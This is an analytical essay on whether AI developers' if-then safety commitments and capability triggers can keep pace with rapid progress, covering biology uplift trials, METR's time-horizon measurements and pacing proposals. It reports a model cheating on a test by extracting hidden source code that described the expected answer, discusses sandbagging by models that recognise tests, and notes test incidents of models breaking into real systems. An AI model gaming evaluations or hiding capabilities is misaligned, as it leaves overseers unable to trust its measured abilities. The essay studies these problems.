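In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it was unsure whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. It later described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily.

Other tests had given similar results that spring. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Developers could use such results to help rule out danger while models did worse than experts, but now that models do better, the results are little help in deciding whether a model is dangerous.

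OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon made similar decisions. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it thought the model's technical knowledge warranted precautions. Google DeepMind's reason is easier to check, since question sets can measure knowledge, but knowledge is less directly connected to the feared harm.

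### What happened in the laboratory

Better evidence has to come from human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

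For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours each weekday on five tasks that resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models and five people without them did so. The table compares these results with what the researchers assumed when planning the trial and with the forecasts of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

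| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Some results suggested that the models helped somewhat. People who had them successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

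The result surprised most of the experts, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. But it offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The model in the earlier example had a 28 percent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model is one that doubles those odds, and a trial of this size raises a false alarm for 5 percent of safe models, finding no effect lowers the chance of danger only to 21 percent, while finding an effect raises it to 74 percent. If a dangerous model is one that triples the odds, the chance falls to 10 percent or rises to 85 percent. This trial could therefore have ruled danger in fairly well but was poor at ruling it out, the opposite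 of the quick tests.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack in ways that could make the results overstate or understate the risk. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so even those who finished had not shown that they could do the whole job. But they couldn't study outside their sessions, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so a determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

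Computer-based trials find much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of questions and problems. On three of the four sets with results from experts using the internet, the novices with models beat the experts. An if-then commitment based on this trial would probably require safeguards, while one based on the laboratory trial might not.

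### Why trials finish too late

Active Site's trial took eight weeks, but developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A team of four had spent more than a year on the trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, about six months after the last session. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

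The delay matters less if a trial finds that a model is dangerous, because newer models will probably help at least as much. But a trial that finds no danger is weak evidence about the models released since.

In METR's account of the lessons from Active Site's trial, one of the people who ran it proposes that researchers run trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that developers give each model in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there. The main shortage is of people who can run trials well. This schedule seems affordable, but it would leave months in which nobody knew whether the quick tests were still reliable. The proposal therefore applies only where developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights they have published.

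### How test scores mislead

Most triggers will have to rely on quicker tests, and weak elicitation can make their scores too low. In the on-screen trial, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best work. Professional testers have more skill but little time. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It said it had not meant to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold.

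Other problems make scores too high. A model may have memorised the answers, so METR keeps many of its tasks private and tests open models only through hosting companies that don't retain the data. A model may also find the answers during the test. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating. Counting a cheated task as a success would overstate the model's ability to do the task without cheating, but counting it as a failure could understate that ability.

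Developers also run out of questions that are hard enough. As Epoch AI explains, a test can't distinguish a very good model from an even better one if both score 100 percent. METR tries to avoid this by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model can complete it half the time. But this measure needs long tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR was then using. Having two experts attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

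*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a commitment's trigger had been 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had met it.

Even a narrow range can be misleading, because the time a task takes people is itself an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling rate of time horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon measured at 20 hours could really be 9 or 46. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size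 would shift the date at which a model seems to reach a trigger by about five months. The data are therefore much better for seeing that models are improving than for deciding whether one has reached a fixed threshold.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a model that can do this could hide a capability only during tests. In the example, if five of the 19 dangerous models that would have reached the alarm score deliberately fell short of it, the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous would rise from 3 percent to about 16 percent. Sandbagging is therefore worse than most other errors, because it makes low scores less reliable, and their reliability was the easy test's one strength. Testers who can read a model's unedited reasoning, as METR could for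 GPT-5.6 Sol, have a better chance of noticing sandbagging.

### METR's update of November 2026

The grey zone extends beyond biology. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the capabilities relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks to its tests, and more open-ended ones that no program can score.

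Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks leading models can complete is still growing exponentially when a computer can check the answers. METR's earlier chart had shown that length doubling every four months. Models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

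But the models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". Such ratings are hard to use as triggers because a borderline result depends on who is judging and what they consider useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these kinds of tasks to remain difficult to establish. More access to confidential evidence doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

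There is also a large gap between performance on tests and in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a model with an estimated horizon of 40 hours could handle tasks of only about an hour inside either company with the same success rate. The ratios are rough because they come from a critic of these forecasts and depend on matching quite different kinds of data. But OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

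Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models were poor at interpreting visual input. A trigger therefore has to specify a kind of task as well as a level of ability. The task should resemble the feared harm as closely as safety allows.

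### Acting on uncertain results

Some supporters of if-then commitments would act as soon as a developer can't rule danger out, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. In the example, this approach misses only one of the 20 dangerous models, but 48 of the 67 models it flags are safe. Whether that is too many false alarms depends on the cost of the response. In the earlier example of a government considering an if-then rule, safeguards costing $1 billion prevented an expected loss of $5 billion if a model was dangerous. They would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above 20 percent, and a flagged model has a 28 percent chance of being dangerous. A pause that cost $3 billion and prevented the same loss would be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above 60 percent.

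The same weak test can therefore justify filters and better security without justifying a long pause. This fits what happened in 2025, when developers added safeguards they could afford. It also helps explain why Anthropic's results did not persuade other companies and governments to act. Once every new model reaches the alarm score, the rule is no longer really conditional, because it requires the same safeguards for all of them.

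Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by preparing early. METR's account of the laboratory trial recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly because filters need months of engineering and testing with customers. A filter that developers have had time to refine will block fewer legitimate questions from scientists.

Developers can also widen the buffer by lowering the alarm score. If the developers in the example lowered it so that 99 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones reached it, they would miss 1 percent of dangerous models instead of 5 percent, but would flag 72 of the 80 safe ones instead of 48. If they instead raised the score so that 70 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones reached it, they would flag only 16 safe models but miss six of the 20 dangerous ones.

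It is also hard to know how wide a buffer is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that relied on a tenfold buffer for short tasks would have far less warning than it expected.

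Experts can consider evidence that no single test captures, but they err in both directions. The forecasters in the laboratory trial expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, and the trial found no increase. Relying on their forecast could have led to a false alarm. Cotra made the opposite mistake about software. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below roughly 15 hours. By early March, the estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. If a commitment's safeguards had been scheduled around that forecast, they might have been ready too late. Publishing forecasts before the results come in, as the trial's researchers did, at least lets people see which way experts tend to err.

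Some laws avoid the difficulty by using a proxy such as training compute, which a developer can calculate before training begins and cannot lower by testing badly. But compute is only loosely related to danger. A very large model might cross the threshold and still know little about biology, which would be a false alarm. A model below the threshold can also gain a dangerous capability without triggering anything. This is becoming more likely because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, more of the improvement in models now comes from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Compute is therefore better suited to deciding which developers must run tests than which models need safeguards. California uses it in a similar way, to decide which models its law covers.

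## Whether triggers can keep up with rapid progress

Even an accurate test can give its warning too late. A model may reach the alarm score just after one round of tests, so the developer doesn't find out until the next round and only then starts building the safeguards. The buffer has to cover all the progress the developer's models make before the safeguards are ready.

### How large the buffer has to be

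The buffer, measured in months of progress at the original pace, must be at least r × (t + s), where t is the number of months between tests, s is the number of months it takes to build the safeguards, and r is the pace of progress relative to the pace when the developer wrote the commitment. For example, if a developer tests every three months and needs nine months to build the safeguards, it needs a buffer of at least 12 months at the original pace. If progress becomes twice as fast, the buffer must be at least 24 months.

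If the developer keeps its old 12-month buffer at the doubled pace, its models can use up half of it before the next test. The other half lasts only three months, but the safeguards take nine, so the developer must halt for six months or break its commitment. A buffer that is too small thus turns a manageable requirement into a long pause, which Anthropic stopped promising in February 2026. More frequent tests wouldn't fix this, because even with continuous testing the buffer would last six months, three months less than the safeguards take.

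AI may also speed up work on the safeguards. If building them took four and a half months instead of nine, the developer would need a buffer of 15 months rather than 24. Halving the time seems plausible for writing filters, but less so for customer trials or building secure data centres.

### How much faster progress has become

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

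According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment. It disclosed that one team member was offered a job by Anthropic during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contributions.

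The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

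METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement that the full evidence supports a doubling.

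The table applies METR's estimate, and both ends of its informal range, to the developer that tests every three months and spends nine months building.

| Pace relative to the original | Buffer needed | How long a 12-month buffer lasts | Halt needed with a 12-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | None |
| 1.3 | 16 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months |
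| 3 | 36 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Even at the low estimate, the delay would be noticeable. But the doubling may not apply to every trigger. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. The method is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm. Models' ability to help with a biological weapon may therefore be improving more slowly than their coding ability, so a developer should estimate the pace of progress separately for each trigger.

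The pace may also keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Each new idea also takes more work to find than the last, so Cotra guesses that the labour speedup today is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

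If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But ideas are also getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to sustain the present pace of progress. If that pace doubled again over the next year, the developer in the example would need a buffer of about 35 months instead of 24.

### The time that a prior agreement saves

Rapid progress makes it more valuable to agree on a response in advance. If a developer needs three months after a warning to decide what to do, its buffer must cover three more months of progress at the original pace, and twice as much progress at the doubled pace. An if-then commitment can remove most of that delay. It can also give employees a reason to start work before the warning, as happened with the filters Anthropic had ready in May 2025. Governments have more to gain from agreeing in advance,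 because legislators may take years to agree on a law.

Agreeing in advance saves little time if the test result is unclear. METR spent eleven weeks studying the pace of research at one company, and both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained quite uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. At the doubled pace, those eleven weeks produced as much progress as about five months at the old rate. A prior agreement also saves little time if people no longer believe in it when it applies and argue about the rule itself.

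### How thresholds fall behind

A threshold can become outdated because the people who set it misjudged where the danger would begin. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its latest model posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. By November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

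Karnofsky's answer to outdated thresholds is to revise them often. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, an early version that a company releases to learn from its faults. Karnofsky thinks it could take decades to develop methods for AI as rigorous as those for nuclear reactors, partly because nobody can study the systems people fear before they exist. Waiting for such methods before regulating would leave the risks unmanaged, and halting development until they were ready would be unrealistic.

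The early frameworks fit this description. Google DeepMind called its first one "exploratory", and OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative". Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on a framework's lack of rigour and more on how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open. Because laws are much harder to revise, he suggests that governments either require broad practices, such as outside audits, and leave the details to companies, or set up expert agencies with limited powers at first.

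This is a good defence of publishing imperfect rules early, but it works less well as progress speeds up. Anthropic has revised its policy about every four months on average, and at the doubled pace, more than eight months of progress at the old rate would happen between revisions. Its largest revision took a year. Frequent revision also gives a developer more chances to loosen its thresholds.

Later levels are even harder to keep up to date. Suppose two levels are 18 months of progress apart, and a developer needs 12 months to detect that a model is approaching a level and build the safeguards. At the original pace, it has six months after finishing one level to define the next. If progress doubles in speed, the levels are only nine months apart, so it must start on the second level three months before its models reach the first. It then has to specify safeguards for models whose predecessors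 it has not yet built. Anthropic, however, now specifies safeguards for only one level ahead, down from two.

A model can also cross several thresholds at once. The same general improvement may make it better at biology, hacking and AI research, and the developer would then need the same security engineers for several sets of safeguards. Sudden jumps make this more likely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. A buffer has to cover such a jump as well as the progress that follows it.

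Mowshowitz thinks the internal models make the acceleration much clearer. Including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's researchers can use these models long before customers can, so a commitment that applies only at release may take effect too late to address the risks of automated research. Westover adds that thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never built a dangerous model. He compares waiting to stop until danger is near with driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.

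Automated research also differs from the other risks because it raises r for all of them. If a developer responds too late to accelerating research, every other buffer may have become too small, whereas a late response to a biological trigger leaves one capability unprotected.

### Earlier warnings and earlier safeguards

Developers can schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar, as Anthropic's first policy did with effective compute. If c is the progress between tests, the buffer must be at least c + r × s. If the developer in the example tests after every three months' worth of progress, it needs a buffer of 21 months at the doubled pace, compared with 24 under quarterly tests. The improvement is small because most of the buffer covers progress made while the developer builds safeguards.

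The developer also has to measure the steps. METR found that faster growth in compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so tests tied to raw training compute would not have become more frequent in response. Tests tied to effective compute would have, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders couldn't check whether a test was due. A general index of capability would be easier to check, though METR warns that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many benchmarks.

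Another repair is for a developer to begin work when it expects a model to reach the trigger within, say, nine months, without waiting for an alarm. But expert forecasts of this acceleration were poor. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A developer that planned for 1.3 and got 1.9 would finish nine months of safeguard work nearly three months late. It could reduce this risk by planning for the fastest pace it considered plausible, though this would cause more false alarms.

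Building the safeguards before any warning is the most effective of these repairs because it removes s from the formula. The developer in the example would then need a buffer of only six months at the doubled pace. Anthropic did some work of this kind in autumn 2026. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

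In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a related choice, in which an AI company shifts computing power from customers to safety research early on. In the model's baseline, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the company starts from a lower risk. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside in most versions of the model.

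The percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can measure yet. Even the better outcomes are very dangerous. Early safeguards are also a harder compromise to accept for people who doubt that a dangerous model will ever arrive. They are easiest to justify when they are cheap or useful for other reasons, as better security against theft usually is.

### Limits on speed

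A developer can also reduce r. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He mainly proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified government agency extend it substantially.

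Anthropic's own experimental wait is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Häggström calculates that if Anthropic were six generations of models away from losing control, the waits would delay that by 84 days in total. He thinks a company that might be about to destroy the world should not make a longer delay depend on its competitors.

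Computer models of AI progress also suggest modest effects. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These delays are all shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might provide. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates are very uncertain and use models from the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement adds little confidence.

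Waiting periods also allow time for testing, a benefit these estimates don't measure. Fourteen days is about as long as METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5. Ninety days would be enough for an eight-week laboratory trial, if the researchers were ready to start at once. Anthropic's promise covers only research on capabilities, so the company can use the new model to work on safeguards during the wait.

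A waiting period is itself an if-then rule, but progress triggers it, without any evidence of danger. Someone must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait, whereas Lifland's estimate assumes the rule would cover every step.

A cap on research compute would avoid that problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend at most 15 percent of their compute on capabilities research and move the rest to customers, safety research and other uses. It roughly estimates that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment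 lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would help more over the long term.

Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify how companies use their computing power. Such audits may be difficult to arrange voluntarily. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

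A cap that always applies is not an if-then commitment, though a commitment could use a fast enough pace of research as its trigger. Anthropic's policy already treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a threshold, and people disputed that autumn whether the company had met it. A regulator could instead let the permitted pace vary with the risk. Lifland and colleagues think this would be ideal if done well, because companies could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety. But they consider it less robust than simpler limits because risk assessments are subjective.

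Nobody has yet turned these ideas into a complete rule. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks the main obstacle to pacing AI is that no one knows what it would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers may otherwise rush into a flawed version. Anthropic aims to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, though it has left itself the option of explaining why it did not. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company thinks rules against deploying dangerous models may also need to cover the speed of research. The framework would need to specify how Anthropic measures its own pace, which METR could estimate only roughly even with confidential data.

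## Risks that no trigger anticipates

More frequent tests and larger buffers help only with dangers that someone has thought to test for. Every trigger is based on a guess about how an AI model could cause a disaster. If the guess is wrong, a developer can keep its commitment while the risk grows from a danger that no trigger covers.

### How people choose triggers

Companies published their first triggers with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed a method. It starts with a threat model, an account of who could cause harm with AI and how. The next step is to identify the capability that would make the harm possible, which becomes the trigger. The last step is to describe a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within about a year. Developers can then design cheaper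 tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval would also pass.

One of his threat models is that attackers might discover software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The trigger is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new flaws. In the limit eval, professional flaw-hunters would get early access to a model, and testers would measure whether the hunters found many more flaws with it.

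Karnofsky's criteria keep the list of risks short. The threat must be plausible, and the capability must be one that might arrive relatively soon. The risk must also require difficult safeguards, because developers should adopt easy ones as soon as a risk seems at all likely. Without safeguards, there must be a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a non-trivial chance of more than $100 billion. The description must also be precise enough to guide the design of a limit eval.

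He ended up with six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping a novice make a basic one, and helping a state develop far more destructive ones. Two concern hacking: finding security flaws, and raising a moderately resourced state to the level of the best intelligence services. The other two are making persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research.

To avoid pure speculation, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some people already have, and he pictured AI as a remote worker who acts only through a computer. This is sensible, but it leaves out most dangers from abilities that no human has. He developed the threat models by talking with company teams, government AI safety institutes and outside experts. As far as he knew, every major effort to set triggers covered roughly the same four areas: weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy. That agreement is only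 mildly reassuring, since people who consult one another can share blind spots. Karnofsky called his list a starting point and wrote that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of any threat on it.

### Where foresight fails

If-then commitments fail most obviously when a hazard arises that nobody imagined. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is unusually open about this problem, listing "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models. No test of a model can establish that claim, because people design tests for the threats they have already listed. The definition of catastrophic risk that Anthropic uses for legal compliance covers only "foreseeable and material" risks.

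A trigger can also cover a harm but miss the way it comes about. Karnofsky's first weapons trigger concerns step-by-step advice to a novice, but he notes that AI might help a terrorist choose a better overall strategy. His hacking triggers are written for a human attacker, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

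Harm can build up from many small events too. Karnofsky leaves out fraud because he expects banks to improve their defences before the losses become too large. Whether he is right depends on how quickly they adapt. If fraud initially costs m a month and the monthly loss halves every h months, the total loss is m × h / ln 2, or about 1.44mh. Suppose AI adds $1 billion a month in fraud. If the loss halves every six months, the total is about $8.7 billion, just under Karnofsky's lower limit. If halving takes two years, the total is about $35 billion. A capability test measures how well a model helps with one fraud, but not how many people will try or how fast banks will respond.

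Other harms depend more on society than on the model. If a government relaxed its controls on DNA synthesis, for example, a model that could advise a novice on biological weapons would become more dangerous, but its test scores would stay the same. Harm from persuasion is even harder to anticipate, because it depends on how elections and the media work. Karnofsky thinks the best response to a very persuasive model might sometimes be to let everyone use it, so that rule-breakers don't gain an advantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left persuasion out because the company thought nobody understood it well enough yet.

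### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers had treated hacking in different ways by the time a model became very good at it, which makes it a useful test case. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Without human help, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to a few partners for defensive work. Mowshowitz observed in *Claude Mythos* that the only earlier model initially kept from the public entirely was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI had acted out of general caution, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

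No trigger in Anthropic's safety framework required the restriction. In a footnote to the model's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, the company wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It based the decision on its findings about the model's hacking ability.

Hacking had never been a formal trigger in the policy. Anthropic put it on a watch list in version 2.2, explaining that the right threshold and safeguards were unclear and that defenders might benefit from the same abilities. The company promised to keep assessing the risk, with tests before or after release, and to consider phased releases or different levels of access for different users. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four thresholds, none of them for hacking. GovAI notes that the company removed the earlier references to cyber operations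 without explanation, perhaps because it had come to think a hacking catastrophe was unlikely. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both set thresholds for hacking. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with Anthropic's policies.

| Framework | Position on hacking | What must follow |
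|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | On a watch list, with no threshold | Assess the risk and consider limiting access |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No threshold | Nothing specific to hacking |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "high" level | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "critical" level | Develops zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
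| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper | The company must approve a safety case before general release |

Mythos Preview appears to meet OpenAI's "high" threshold easily. OpenAI's rule would therefore have required safeguards, though not necessarily a release limited to a few partners. The model might also have met the "critical" threshold, depending on how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be. Google DeepMind's threshold would have required an estimate of attackers' costs, which is hard to derive from a list of flaws a model has found.

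People disagree about what Anthropic's footnote implies. The forum post *anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do i think* treats it as an admission that the policy failed to hold back a dangerous model. A commenter replied that the model may pose a different kind of danger from those the policy addresses. Both could be right. Anthropic reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and handles others elsewhere. Its separate legal compliance framework covers cyberattacks. But the company's main safety policy still didn't require it to hold back a model it considered too dangerous to sell.

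People had already imagined this kind of risk. Karnofsky had proposed two hacking triggers, and Anthropic's own watch list had mentioned both zero-day exploits and the kind of limited release the company eventually chose. It was harder to judge how serious the danger would be and how soon it would arrive. Karnofsky somewhat misjudged this too, since he thought the case for hacking triggers was probably weaker than for some of the others. He estimated that a surge in valuable flaws could cause tens of billions of dollars in damage a year, but was unsure whether this would justify costly safeguards.

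Anthropic used its own discretion to make up for the gap in its list. On 2 April, it had clarified that it could still pause development even where the policy didn't require it. A less careful company with the same policy could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking any of its commitments.

### Safeguards that serve many purposes

One reply is that if-then commitments can help without perfect foresight. A company that secures its model weights to keep them from being used to build biological weapons also protects them from thieves who want a hacking tool. Capabilities also tend to improve together, so a model that is dangerous in an unexpected way will often have already met another trigger.

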